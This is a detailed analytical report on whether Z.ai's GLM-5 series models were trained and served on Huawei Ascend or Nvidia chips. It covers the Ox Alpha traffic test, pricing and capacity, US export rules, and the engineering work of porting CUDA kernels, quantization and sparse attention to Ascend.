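Z.ai probably used Nvidia chips for at least some of GLM-5's reinforcement learning, which would make the claim that it was "trained entirely on Ascend" false. The evidence on pre-training is thinner, mainly Z.ai's silence and the South China Morning Post's source, but both make it unlikely that pre-training used Ascend chips.

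### GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2

GLM-5.1 has the same architecture and configuration as GLM-5, and its model card cites the same technical report, according to SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.1*. Z.ai therefore most likely made the new version by further post-training the same base model. If so, it was pre-trained on the same chips as GLM-5, long before the site opened.

GLM-5.2 followed in June and led the rankings of open-weight models within a week. Tom's Hardware described it as "purportedly trained entirely on Huawei Ascend accelerators", without Nvidia hardware. The caveat is warranted because the article doesn't attribute the claim to a statement by Z.ai, and the claim could have come from the earlier stories about GLM-5.

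The claim's plausibility depends on where GLM-5.2's base model came from. If Z.ai continued from GLM-5's base, then for "entirely on Ascend" to be true, Z.ai would also have had to pre-train GLM-5 on Ascend, which is unlikely. If Z.ai pre-trained a new base after February, the claim is more believable, though the schedule would have been tight. A cluster of 10,000 Ascend 910Cs running at 30% of peak speed could repeat GLM-5's pre-training in about 33 days. Z.ai had several clusters of at least that size by July, but it's unclear whether their chips were Chinese.

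This work is unlikely to have happened at the site. A model released in June would need to finish pre-training by about May, at least two months before Bloomberg reported that part of the site was running.

### Why post-training can run on different chips

Pre-training produces a file of numbers, the model's parameters, which for GLM-5 takes up about 1.5 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter. Any cluster with enough memory and suitable software can load this file and continue training, even if the cluster is in a different building or uses a different make of chip.

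Developers can divide reinforcement learning further. Z.ai's system for GLM-5 already generates attempts on one group of accelerators and updates the parameters on another. The groups exchange only finished attempts and, after a set number of updates, new parameters. The generating group doesn't need training software, and Z.ai already had GLM-5 serving on Ascend chips in February 2026. The easiest way for Z.ai to use Chinese chips in training a flagship model would therefore be to generate the attempts on them.

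Using two kinds of chip has a price. Chips round numbers differently, and their kernels add numbers up in different orders, so the same model assigns slightly different probabilities to the same token on each. Reinforcement learning is sensitive to this difference. Z.ai's researchers measure it for every token with the ratio

ρ = (probability on the training chips) / (probability on the generating chips).

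If the two groups agreed perfectly, ρ would always be 1. One stage of GLM-5's post-training ignored every token for which ρ was below 1/2 or above 2. The CUDA top-k kernel could cause this kind of disagreement because its selections varied, so the two groups could attend to different parts of the text. Mixing Nvidia and Ascend chips would probably increase the disagreement, and engineers would have to find and fix each kernel responsible.

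Post-training also suits a partly filled data center better than pre-training does. A pre-training run needs a large part of the cluster to be finished and stable before it starts. In an example from Z.ai's researchers, 64 accelerators in eight servers generate post-training attempts together. An operator can add such groups as new servers arrive. Each server sends a regular signal, and if one fails, the system removes it and sends its requests to others.

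### What the site could have trained since July

GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, is the GLM-5.2 base with more post-training. Z.ai must have done that post-training between about June and August. The site is known to have been running for part of that time, so some or all of the work could have happened there. But Z.ai also had other clusters, and engineers working to a deadline might well prefer one they already knew.

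GLM-5.3-Flash came out in the same month. Z.ai trained it on 30 trillion tokens, slightly more than GLM-5's 28.5 trillion, so this was a full pre-training run. Computing time alone would not have ruled out training it at the site. 10,000 Ascend 910Cs running at 30% of peak speed would need about 21 hours per billion active parameters, or about nine days for a model with 10 billion. But post-training and testing still had to follow, and Z.ai is unlikely to have risked a full run on a site that had only just opened. The pre-training more likely took place elsewhere, or at the site before Bloomberg's report. Z.ai served the model on Chinese chips, but that doesn't show which chips it used for training.

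Z.ai had about four months to use the site for GLM-5.4, which was released on 23 November. The company says a new design lets the model match others with two to three trillion parameters, according to The Business Times. A developer can change an existing model's design without pre-training it again. Z.ai added sparse attention to GLM-5 after the main training, using a short warm-up and then 20 billion tokens, less than 0.1% of the model's training data. If the change in GLM-5.4 was similar, even a small part of the site could have handled it.

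GLM-5.5 best fits the site's purpose as Bloomberg reported it, helping develop Z.ai's most advanced models. With about 3 trillion parameters, it would be four times the size of GLM-5. If Z.ai kept the same proportion of active parameters and the same number of training tokens, pre-training would take about four times as much computation as GLM-5's. One cluster of 10,000 Ascend 910Cs running at 30% of peak speed would need about 133 days, almost exactly the time from Bloomberg's report to the end of November. Three such clusters working together at the same efficiency would need about six weeks.

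So the site could have hosted GLM-5.5's pre-training with only 5% to 10% of its capacity filled. This estimate assumes that the run went smoothly, which is rare on a new cluster. It also shows only what was possible, since no source says where Z.ai is training GLM-5.5.

### Why GLM-5.5 is late

Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026, two unnamed people told Reuters. One of them attributed the delay partly to American companies getting better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one. This person said Z.ai had hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year, but that new US restrictions on computing could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.

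Distillation safeguards had already delayed the model by late November. The restrictions on computing had been in force for only a week and might delay it further. The missed November date is therefore not evidence that Chinese chips had failed at training, but the report doesn't rule out hardware trouble, since the safeguards were only part of the reason for the delay.

The GLM-5 technical report shows one way Z.ai's training depended on American models. To choose math and science problems for reinforcement learning, the researchers kept those that GLM-4.7 rarely or never solved but that "stronger teacher models", such as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, could. Selecting problems this way is different from training on a stronger model's answers, but both require access to that model, and a gigawatt of Chinese chips does not restore that access.

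Reuters also reports that Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites The Information as reporting that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to the development of Moonshot's Kimi K3. Neither statement is about Z.ai. The only evidence in these reports that Z.ai depends on Nvidia chips abroad is one person's remark that the new restrictions could delay GLM-5.5.

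### Does Z.ai still use Nvidia chips elsewhere?

That remark is nevertheless the best evidence that Z.ai still uses Nvidia chips, or planned to. The restrictions come from a US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Until then, a Chinese company could use advanced Nvidia chips by renting time in a data center abroad. Under the new rule, a supplier needs a license if the data center provides Chinese companies with more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100s or 330 of the newer B200s, according to Cornelißen. The rule would not directly affect a model that Z.ai trained only on Chinese chips in China.

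It could still affect such a model indirectly. If Z.ai trains in China but serves foreign customers from rented Nvidia chips, losing those chips might force it to move the customers to its Chinese clusters, leaving less capacity for training. Other Chinese developers that lose access abroad will also compete for Huawei's limited output, which could delay Z.ai in filling its site with chips, even if Z.ai uses no Nvidia chips itself.

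Z.ai has operations abroad. According to Digital Applied's description of the company's subscription for programmers, all of Z.ai's services are based in Singapore. Data centers in Singapore and neighboring countries can legally buy Nvidia chips, and GLM-5 runs on both Nvidia and Chinese chips, according to The Decoder. Nvidia chips are therefore a natural choice for the overseas business, but services based in Singapore could run on computers in another country.

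Z.ai's accounts for the first half of 2026 list computing service fees but do not identify the chips, so they don't settle the question. The fees probably reflect serving more than training, because they fall under cost of sales, which normally covers serving customers, while companies usually record the training of new models under research. The entire cost of sales, about $100 million, would rent about 3,000 Nvidia B300s for six months at $7.72 an hour each, the late-October price reported by The Business Times.

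Z.ai stated in its prospectus that it relied on no item subject to US export rules, but the statement covers a period that ended before Z.ai trained GLM-5, and it may not extend to rented chips. It is therefore compatible with the signs that GLM-5's post-training used Nvidia hardware.

Chinese developers can also get Nvidia chips inside China. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis says its data show that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached the country, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That is more than the planned capacity of Z.ai's site. Nothing links these chips to Z.ai, but their presence means that a data center in China does not necessarily use Chinese chips.

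Z.ai was probably still using some Nvidia chips in late 2026, most likely rented ones abroad. The evidence is weaker on whether those chips were used in training GLM-5.5. "Nvidia-free" therefore describes the gigawatt site, and there is no good basis for applying it to the whole company.

The new rule may bring the two closer together. Operators have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a license or cut off access, so some rentals may continue until then. After that, the threshold will make training a flagship model abroad impractical. At 30% of peak speed, 750 H100s would need almost a year to repeat GLM-5's pre-training and nearly four years for GLM-5.5, on the assumptions above. Serving and some kinds of post-training can run on much smaller groups of chips, but because Z.ai is on the Entity List, it may not be able to use even the amount that other Chinese companies can rent without a license.

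SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to respond by training in China and running inference overseas. Z.ai would then train GLM-5.5's successors mainly at the gigawatt site and its other domestic clusters.

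## Which GLM services run on Chinese chips?

GLM-5.3-Flash is the only GLM service for which Z.ai has publicly said that Chinese chips handled all the traffic. In an anonymous test lasting about a week in August 2026, the model processed roughly 10 trillion tokens a day. Z.ai does not appear to have said which chips run its larger models, GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.4. It called the August test its first attempt to serve heavy traffic from a large cluster of Chinese chips, so its earlier traffic must have run on other hardware or smaller Chinese clusters.

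### The Ox Alpha test

On 20 August, a free model called Ox Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to many companies' models, and on OpenCode, an open-source programming assistant. OpenCode promised a "near-unlimited" quota for one week and said the provider had prepared capacity for 100 trillion tokens a day, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Says Chinese Firm Is Behind Mysterious Model Ox Alpha* (2026). OpenRouter's *Ox Alpha* page described the provider as an anonymous third party that developed and operated the model. OpenRouter only forwarded requests and did not run the model on its own hardware.

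Developers soon suspected that Ox Alpha came from Z.ai. An independent researcher found that Ox Alpha and GLM-5.3 gave the same token count for each of 25 test prompts, according to *10万张国产算力卡扛起“牛来”* (李明明, 2026) in the STAR Market Daily. On the evening of 26 August, Z.ai confirmed that the model was its own and released it as GLM-5.3-Flash, with 320 billion parameters, 18 billion of them active. Z.ai had also released GLM-5 anonymously at first, in February. That model appeared on OpenRouter as "Pony Alpha" and processed more than 40 billion tokens on its first day, according to the Hugging Face post on GLM-5.

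Ox Alpha's traffic was far heavier. It processed about 23.2 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the seven days to 25 August, twice as many as the runner-up, a DeepSeek model. 吕 (2026), in *10万张国产卡撑起智谱新模型线上流量*, gives 62 trillion for OpenRouter and OpenCode together. 李明明 gives this figure as one day's traffic, while 马 (2026), in *“牛来”模型被智谱认领！价格大跳水，10万张国产芯片承载*, gives it both as one day's traffic and as the total. It is almost certainly the total, because 晚点LatePost's *智谱推出对标DeepSeek的轻量旗舰模型，由10万国产卡支持* reports just over 50 trillion for the first five days. Subtracting OpenRouter's share leaves about 39 trillion tokens for OpenCode, if both counts cover the same days.

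The average was therefore about a tenth of the announced capacity. Some accounts confuse the two. 龙 wrote in *智谱新模型“牛来”跑在10万国产卡上，SemiAnalaysis评价“英伟达护城河再受考验”* that the test handled 100 trillion tokens every day, and quoted SemiAnalysis as making the same claim. At that rate, the test would have passed 62 trillion tokens on its first day.

Even a tenth of that capacity was more than twice the 4.2 trillion tokens a day that Z.ai had reported for all its services in November 2025. On OpenRouter alone, Ox Alpha processed nearly two-thirds as many tokens as all Chinese models together had in the week of 10–16 August, which 证券时报's *海外神秘大模型“牛来”，原来是智谱的！* gives as 36.84 trillion. But these counts include prompts, which are long in programming work, and Yicai Global notes that they don't measure users or successful tasks. People also use a model more when it is free.

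Z.ai's technical description, *GLM-5.3-Flash*, states that Chinese AI chips served all of this traffic, and the company's launch post on X, *Introducing GLM-5.3-Flash*, repeats the claim. Outsiders can't easily check it, since a model's token counts can reveal its developer but not the chips it runs on. The claim is probably true, because a prominent false statement would be risky for a listed company, but it covers only the test.

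### How many chips, and whose?

According to Z.ai's technical description, the service runs on "tens of thousands of domestically developed accelerators". Many news reports give the number as 100,000 or more. 龙 and the trade publication All About Industries both attribute the larger number to Z.ai's technical documentation, but the English version does not contain it. The attribution may come from a misreading of LatePost, which reported hearing of more than 100,000 chips and then quoted the technical document on the chips' cost efficiency.

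The larger number has better support elsewhere. 李明明 wrote that Z.ai had disclosed it, and 吕 wrote that Z.ai had officially confirmed it on 27 August. Z.ai therefore probably gave the number to reporters but left it out of its English text.

The two versions may not conflict. Chinese speakers count large numbers in units of ten thousand, so "tens of thousands" could be a loose translation of a phrase that includes 100,000. The 100,000 figure could also be a count of dies, which would mean 50,000 chips if they are 910Cs.

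The announced capacity of 100 trillion tokens a day, if genuine, favors the larger number of chips, 100,000 rather than 30,000. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, or 36 billion operations per token for GLM-5.3-Flash. To reach the announced capacity, 100,000 chips as fast as the 910C would have to run at 28% of their peak 8-bit speed, which is plausible. 30,000 chips would have to run at 93%, which no operator achieves. But reusing stored results for repeated text would greatly reduce the work, so the smaller number remains possible. The actual traffic is consistent with either number, because it would have needed only 3% of the arithmetic speed of 100,000 such chips.

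Z.ai did not name a chip maker. LatePost and 李明明 heard that the suppliers may be Huawei, Hygon and Moore Threads, and Z.ai did not comment when LatePost reported this. Cambricon and Moore Threads announced on release day that their chips could run the model, according to UDLAP's *Zhipu AI shares jump*, but compatibility is not evidence that Z.ai bought their chips for its own service.

Z.ai's technical description gives one weak clue about which chip Z.ai uses, mentioning the "relatively limited compute and memory capacity" of each chip. The 910C has more memory than an Nvidia H100, so this phrase better fits the older 910B or another maker's chip. It could still mean the 910C if Z.ai was comparing it with Nvidia's newest products.

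No source appears to link the service to the gigawatt site, though All About Industries describes both in one article. That article also reports, apparently based on Bloomberg's reporting, that the site had at least 10,000 Chinese chips installed. 中财网 gave the same number without citing a source. If the number in July was close to that minimum, most of the chips running Ox Alpha must have been elsewhere, unless Z.ai installed tens of thousands more within a month.

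The site would have had room for 100,000 910Cs, which with cooling would use 170 to 210 megawatts, about a fifth of its capacity. But Z.ai had several clusters by July and could have spread the traffic over more than one location, because requests are independent.

### What Z.ai charges

At launch, Z.ai charged customers outside China $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for GLM-5.3-Flash. Its prices in China were about a fifth lower, and it halved them for the first two weeks. LatePost reports the Chinese prices were exactly one-tenth of GLM-5.3's, which gives the second row of this table. "Cached input" is text the system has already processed, so it can reuse the results.

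| Model | Input (yuan per million tokens) | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.8 | 0.23 | 2.8 |
| GLM-5.3 | 8 | 2.3 | 28 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, off-peak | 1.5 | 0.05 | 4.5 |

Z.ai claims that its cost per token on Chinese chips is comparable to that of mainstream Nvidia chips. A low price doesn't show that the chips are cheap to run, because pricing is a commercial decision. The service was free during the test, even though the chips cost as much as ever.

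Much of the price difference between GLM-5.3-Flash and GLM-5.3 comes from their design. Flash has 18 billion active parameters, compared with 40 billion for GLM-5.3, does a third as much computation in attention, and uses less than a quarter of the KV cache. These changes would save money on any chip, but they seem too small to explain a tenfold difference in price.

Usage quotas in Z.ai's subscription for programmers, the GLM Coding Plan, may reflect the difference in cost between the two models better than their prices do. Subscribers can use three times as much GLM-5.3-Flash as GLM-5.3, a ratio much closer to the difference in computation. If Z.ai sets these quotas by the capacity each model takes up, much of the tenfold price gap is a commercial decision rather than a difference in cost.

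Competition is one likely reason. In August, DeepSeek raised the output price of V4-Flash from 2 yuan to 4.5 yuan off-peak and 9 yuan at peak times, citing a shortage of computing power. Usage of V4-Flash on OpenCode then fell by half. LatePost describes GLM-5.3-Flash as a direct rival to V4-Flash, so Z.ai had good reason to charge less than DeepSeek whatever its own costs were.

Other companies can also host GLM-5.3-Flash, since Z.ai published its parameters. SiliconFlow's *关于GLM-5.3-Flash* lists it at the same $0.15 and $0.50 as Z.ai. The page doesn't identify the hardware, and a host using Nvidia chips could also match Z.ai's price.

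The cost per token also depends on how busy the chips are. An operator pays for most of the equipment whether or not anyone uses it, so a cluster running at a tenth of its capacity costs nearly ten times as much per token as a full one. An operator may therefore set a low price to attract enough traffic to keep the chips busy.

The price of cached input looks like a better clue, because caching uses memory to save computation. Z.ai charges 29% of the normal input price for cached input, while DeepSeek charges about 3%. The higher ratio would make sense if Z.ai's chips were short of memory. But GLM-5.3 has the same ratio, and Z.ai hasn't stated that this model runs on Chinese chips, so the ratio may be company policy.

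### The other services

| Service | Hardware stated |
|---|---|
| GLM-5, from February 2026 | Chinese chips from four makers used for inference; share of traffic not given |
| GLM-5.1-HighSpeed, from May | None |
| GLM-5.2, API and Coding Plan | None |
| GLM-5.3, API and Coding Plan | None |
| Ox Alpha test, 20–26 August | Chinese chips for all traffic; maker not named |
| GLM-5.3-Flash since its release | 100,000 Chinese chips, as disclosed to reporters |
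| GLM-5.4, Coding Plan, from November | None |
| Customers' own installations | Customer's choice; Ascend is one option |

Customers can use GLM-5.3-Flash through Z.ai's pay-per-token API, its Coding Plan and its chat service. The evidence that Chinese chips still served the model after the test comes from reporters, mainly 李明明, who wrote that the same 100,000 chips handled both the test and the service after it. Those reports were published the day after the release, and Z.ai could have changed the hardware since.

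For the larger models, the best evidence is Z.ai's Chinese-language announcement, quoted in 东方财富网's *智谱：GLM-5.3-Flash跑在国产芯片上* (2026). The company wrote that it had just tried for the first time to serve large-scale traffic from a big cluster of Chinese chips. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 were already in use by then, so they must have run on non-Chinese chips, on smaller Chinese clusters, or on both. Z.ai may have used smaller Chinese clusters, because in February it had named four Chinese chipmakers for GLM-5's inference. But if Chinese chips had already been serving most of its traffic, Z.ai probably would not have called the August test a first.

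GLM-5.4 joined the Coding Plan on 23 November. TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026) describes the model's features but not its hardware, and notes that Z.ai had not yet published a full technical introduction.

It is less clear whether the fast version of GLM-5.1 runs on Chinese chips. ZhiKe AI reports in *Zhipu AI Unveils GLM-5.1-HighSpeed, Achieving 400 Tokens/s and 6× Faster Generation* that it produces up to 400 tokens per second, more than six times as many as the standard version. ZhiKe AI attributes the speed to changes in scheduling, attention and how work is divided among chips, but doesn't identify the chips.

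The speed doesn't show which chips are used either. GLM-5.1 has 40 billion active parameters. If each takes 8 bits and the model generates one token at a time, 400 tokens per second requires reading 16 terabytes of parameters per second. Five Huawei 910Cs or five Nvidia H100s have enough combined memory bandwidth for that, though a real system would need more of either chip.

Customers who install GLM themselves choose their own hardware. Z.ai says GLM-5.3-Flash can run on every Chinese AI chip, according to *Zhipu AI presenta el GLM-5.3-Flash con 100 000 chips chinos* (2026). vLLM's *GLM-5.3-Flash* explains how to run the model on Huawei's Ascend chips, and Z.ai's repository page for the GLM-5 series has a note on Ascend for GLM-5.2. The same repository offers GLM-5.2 in FP8, which suits Nvidia's H100 but not Huawei's 910C, so Z.ai evidently expects customers to use both Nvidia and Huawei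 chips. The number of customers who have chosen Chinese chips is unknown.

### How much serving capacity does Z.ai have?

Z.ai's prices and usage limits suggest that capacity was tight for much of 2026. The company raised prices to 28 yuan per million output tokens in the first half of the year. It offered the fast version of GLM-5.1 only to selected business customers, according to BestHub's *How GLM‑5.1‑highspeed Achieves 7× Faster Inference*. Even for GLM-5.3-Flash, it limited trial passes for the Coding Plan to 10,000 a day. This doesn't prove a shortage, since a company with a better model can charge more, and trial limits also protect paid subscriptions.

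Under the Coding Plan's current rules, each request uses up points, and requests made in off-peak hours or at weekends use half as many. Z.ai would have little reason to offer this discount if it had plenty of chips at all hours, so it seems to run short during the busiest working hours and have spare capacity at other times.

By November the pressure may have eased somewhat. Subscribers on several versions of the Coding Plan received a 50% larger allowance for GLM-5.4. This doesn't show that Z.ai can do without Nvidia chips rented abroad, because operators still had time to comply with the new US restrictions.

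These limits are hard to reconcile with the 100 trillion tokens a day announced in August. The same chips could process about 33 to 45 trillion GLM-5.3 tokens a day, judging by active parameters or the Coding Plan's quotas. That is around ten times Z.ai's total traffic in November 2025. Paid demand may have grown enough to use most of this capacity, or the announced figure may have been exaggerated, since the test never came close to it.

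Another possibility is that the Chinese cluster can't easily take over the larger models' traffic. At 8 bits per parameter, GLM-5.3 needs about 744 gigabytes for its parameters, while GLM-5.3-Flash needs 320. On chips with 64 gigabytes each, one copy of GLM-5.3 would take at least 12 chips just to hold its parameters, and users' conversations would need additional memory. Z.ai could then have plenty of capacity for its small model but too little for its large ones.

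## How was software written for CUDA made to run GLM on Chinese chips?

Z.ai kept most of the software that defines and serves GLM-5 and replaced the layers closest to the chip. Adapters let PyTorch and the open-source serving engines use Huawei's CANN in place of Nvidia's CUDA. Z.ai also wrote new kernels for the model's sparse attention and compressed its parameters to fit on one Ascend server with room left for users' conversations. The company has described this work in detail only for serving on Ascend.

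### The layers between a model and a chip

Developers usually write a model in PyTorch, a framework that treats it as a series of operations such as matrix multiplications. For each operation, PyTorch calls a kernel, often from a library that the chip's maker supplies. A compiler translates kernels into the chip's instructions. A runtime allocates memory and launches the kernels, and a driver passes the commands to the hardware. A serving engine, such as vLLM or SGLang, runs the model for many users at once by grouping their requests into batches and managing the KV cache.

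| Layer | Nvidia | Ascend | What happens to code written for Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model definition | PyTorch | PyTorch with torch_npu | Mostly carries over |
| Serving engine | vLLM, SGLang | vLLM with the vLLM-Ascend plugin; SGLang with Ascend support | Partly carries over |
| Kernels | CUDA kernels | CANN's library and custom Ascend C kernels | Standard kernels have replacements; developers must rewrite custom ones |
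| Communication between chips | NCCL | HCCL | Huawei's library takes over |
| Compilation | CUDA Graph, TorchInductor | ACL Graph | Only partly replaced |
| Runtime and driver | CUDA | CANN | Huawei's software takes over |

PyTorch code carries over most easily. The adapter torch_npu connects PyTorch's operations to CANN kernels, so a line of code that multiplies two matrices can stay the same. Zuo and colleagues, describing Huawei's own system, call porting with such adapters "almost friction-free", which is believable for a model built from standard operations. But torch_npu can only redirect an operation to an existing kernel. Developers of new models often write their own CUDA kernels for the parts that standard ones handle slowly, and someone has to write an Ascend version of each.

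The serving engines need more changes. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes vLLM-Ascend as a separate, fast-changing codebase that overrides substantial parts of vLLM. It supplies its own attention kernels, quantization code and versions of some models. A feature that works in vLLM on Nvidia chips may therefore be missing or behave differently on Ascend. Z.ai's *GLM-5* model card also lists a third engine, xLLM, and links to a separate guide for Ascend users.

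On Nvidia chips, PyTorch's TorchInductor compiler can automatically merge operations into new kernels while the model runs. Yu found no equivalent for serving on Ascend. ACL Graph can save time by recording and replaying a sequence of kernel launches, but it doesn't write new kernels. If CANN's library has no merged kernel for a set of operations, they run one by one until a programmer writes a merged kernel for them.

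### Separate matrix and vector cores

Kernels are hard to carry over because Ascend chips divide the work differently from Nvidia's. Each die of the 910C has 24 matrix cores, which Huawei calls cube cores, and 48 vector cores. The vector cores do most of the arithmetic other than matrix multiplication, such as adding lists of numbers, computing exponentials and converting between number formats. Nvidia's chips also have matrix units, but these sit in the same core as the general-purpose units and share fast local memory with them.

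On the Ascend 910B, the two kinds of core run separate instructions and have separate buffers. They exchange data through global memory, which all the cores share, according to *AscendFHE* (2026), a paper on encrypted computing with this chip. The programmer must make each kind of core wait until the other's data is ready.

Attention shows why this matters:

1. The matrix cores multiply the new token's "query" by the "keys" of earlier tokens, which gives a score for each earlier token.
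2. The vector cores turn the scores into weights that add up to 1.
3. The matrix cores use the weights to combine the "values" of the earlier tokens.

The data has to move between the matrix cores and the vector cores twice. A fast CUDA kernel avoids such transfers by keeping the scores in a core's local memory, so a line-by-line translation would not run well on a 910B. An Ascend programmer instead divides the calculation into small blocks, called tiles, so that the matrix cores can work on one tile while the vector cores finish the previous one.

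Programmers write these kernels in Ascend C, Huawei's extension of C++. Each kernel copies data in, computes, and copies the result out, as *AscendCraft* (2026) describes. According to *ENEC* (2026), queues keep the stages in order: one operation puts its result in a queue, and the next takes it out.

The tiles must also fit into the local memory. Each vector core on the 910B has one 192-kibibyte buffer for inputs, outputs and intermediate results. Scores for 200,000 earlier tokens, at 4 bytes each, would take about four times that much space.

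The shape of the data also affects speed. The matrix unit can complete one 16-by-16 multiplication per cycle, according to *Vectorization Of Narrow Matrix Multiplication for Ascend AI Inference Acceleration* (2026). When a model decodes for a single user, the new token fills only one of the 16 rows. Processing several tokens together fills more rows.

Each new family of models adds to this work because, as *CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan and Su, 2026) points out, it brings new kinds of attention and expert routing that programmers have to re-tile and reschedule for Ascend. New chips add to the work too. The Ascend 950 keeps the 910B's basic matrix operations but changes the vector side, according to *CANNBot-CAKE* (2026). One of the chip's new modes runs many threads at once and suits irregular memory access. CUDA works in a similar way, so this mode may make some CUDA kernels easier to port. However,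 programmers will have to revise kernels that they tuned for the 910B's vector cores.

### Fitting GLM-5 on one machine

Z.ai's engineers first worked on reducing memory use, because they wanted to run GLM-5 on a single Atlas 800T A3, a Huawei server. vLLM's *GLM-5 & GLM-5.1*, a guide to running the model on Ascend, lists the Atlas 800 A3 with 1,024 gigabytes of memory (8 × 128). The older Atlas 800 A2 has half as much. The table uses Z.ai's rounded figure of 750 billion parameters.

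| Bits per parameter | Size of GLM-5 | Memory left on an A3 | Memory left on an A2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,500 GB | Does not fit | Does not fit |
| 8 | 750 GB | 274 GB | Does not fit |
| 4 | 375 GB | 649 GB | 137 GB |

An A3 can hold the 8-bit version of the model, although Z.ai presents 4-bit compression as the way to fit it on one machine. SGLang's guide to GLM-5.2, which is probably the same size, includes instructions for running an 8-bit version on one A3. The guide also lists a single A2 for this version, which must be a mistake if the A2 has 512 gigabytes. The main benefit of 4 bits on an A3 is extra room for the KV cache. A conversation of 200,000 tokens needs about 18 gigabytes of cache, so the memory left after loading the parameters could hold at most 15 such conversations with 8-bit parameters and 36 with 4-bit ones. vLLM recommends the 4-bit version for long texts for this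 reason.

On an A2, even the 4-bit version leaves little memory free. vLLM's sample settings allow 8 requests of up to 32,768 tokens each on an A2, compared with 16 requests of up to 200,000 tokens each on an A3. These are upper limits, and the A3 may not be able to hold 16 full-length requests at once.

Z.ai used 8-bit weights and 8-bit activations (W8A8) for the attention and ordinary feed-forward blocks. Activations are the intermediate results that pass through the network. The experts, which contain nearly all the parameters, have 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations (W4A8). The compressed model is therefore slightly larger than the 375 gigabytes in the table.

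Compression to fewer bits means rounding. An 8-bit format for whole numbers can represent 127 steps on either side of zero, so a simple method chooses the step size

s = (largest absolute value) / 127

and stores each value as the nearest whole number of steps. Outliers make this inaccurate. Suppose that most activations lie between −1 and 1 but one is 100. The step size is then 0.79, and every ordinary value becomes −0.79, 0 or 0.79. With 4 bits there are only about 7 steps on either side, so an outlier does even more damage.

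To suppress outliers, Z.ai used a published method called QuaRot. It multiplies the activations x by a rotation matrix R and the weights W by the inverse of R. The result of the layer stays the same, because

(xR)(R⁻¹W) = xW.

But the rotation spreads each outlier over many values. In a list of 4,096 activations, the outlier of 100 contributes about 1.6 to each value after a suitable rotation. The step size falls from 0.79 to roughly 0.03, so the ordinary values keep most of their detail.

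Another method, Flex_AWQ_SSZ, calibrates the scale factors. Its name suggests that it builds on AWQ, a technique that uses activations to identify the most important weights and protect them. Z.ai had already trained GLM-5 to tolerate 4-bit parameters, and it applied the methods with msModelSlim, a Huawei compression tool. Z.ai reports no significant loss of accuracy but gives no test scores for the compressed model.

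The 910B can multiply two 8-bit whole numbers or two 4-bit ones, but W4A8 pairs 4-bit weights with 8-bit activations. A kernel would probably have to expand the weights to 8 bits before multiplying. The compression would then reduce memory use and the time spent reading weights, but not the amount of arithmetic.

For the newer Ascend 950DT, vLLM's guide recommends a version of GLM-5.1 with 4-bit weights and activations, which the chip supports directly. The guide describes a machine with 96 gigabytes of memory per chip, a third less than the 144 gigabytes Huawei announced. Huawei may be selling versions with different amounts of memory.

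### What sparse attention requires

GLM-5 uses a form of sparse attention that DeepSeek developed. To pick the 2,048 tokens that the model will attend to, the indexer gives each earlier token s a score:

score(s) = Σⱼ wⱼ · ReLU(qⱼ · kₛ).

Here kₛ is a short list of numbers that describes the earlier token. Each qⱼ is one of several such lists for the current token, and wⱼ is the importance of that list. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

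In a text of 200,000 tokens, keeping only the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens reduces the main attention step to about 1% of its former size. But the indexer still has to score all 200,000, and the selected tokens may be scattered across memory. The calculation also switches from matrix work (the products) to vector work (ReLU and the selection) and back to matrix work (the main attention), which is awkward on an Ascend chip.

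### The three fused kernels

Z.ai's engineers fused kernels, combining several operations into one. When the operations run as separate kernels, each kernel writes its result to memory and the next one reads it back. Each kernel launch also takes time, which adds up during decode because each step contains little work.

**Lightning Indexer** combines the score calculation, ReLU and selection of the top 2,048 tokens into one kernel. The chip can fetch the next block of data while it processes the current one. A fused kernel can also discard low-scoring tokens as it runs instead of storing every score, but Z.ai doesn't say whether its kernel does.

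**Sparse Flash Attention** fetches the selected tokens from the KV cache and computes attention at the same time. At 16 bits per number, each token takes 1,152 bytes of GLM-5's cache in every layer. Fetching 2,048 tokens moves about 2.4 megabytes per layer, far more than a core's local buffer can hold, so the kernel has to process them in pieces.

Chips before the Ascend 950 have 512-byte memory blocks, which make these scattered reads less efficient. Reading one token's data takes three blocks, or 1,536 bytes, and a quarter of that traffic is wasted. The 950 avoids this waste because its blocks are 128 bytes and the data fits exactly into nine of them.

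**MLAPO** (Multi-head Latent Attention Pre-processing Optimization) prepares the data for the compressed form of attention that GLM-5 uses. It merges 13 small operations into one, which cuts the number of launches per step from 1,040 to 80 across 80 layers. It also uses the matrix and vector cores in parallel.

According to vLLM's guide, MLAPO speeds up decode considerably for W8A8 models but uses more memory, and it may not help W4A8 models. Z.ai describes MLAPO and W4A8 as parts of the same adaptation but does not report what each contributed.

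Fusion can also hide results that another part of the model needs. In GLM-5.2, the indexer reuses a compressed form of the query from the main attention path, according to the documentation for Huawei's MindStudio development tools. MLAPO computes this value internally, so it has to pass it on to the indexer. A fused kernel written for a model without an indexer might not do that.

Meanwhile, the CUDA software keeps improving. LMSYS (2026), the group behind SGLang, describes a faster top-k kernel for GLM-5.2. To get the same improvement on another maker's chips, a developer may have to rewrite the kernel.

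### Keeping the chips busy

Z.ai adapted both vLLM-Ascend and SGLang, and most of its changes to these engines reduce the time that chips spend waiting.

After each decode step, the server's CPU normally needs the generated token before it can prepare the next step, and the accelerator sits idle if it has to wait. Z.ai's asynchronous scheduling in vLLM copies the token and prepares the next step at the same time.

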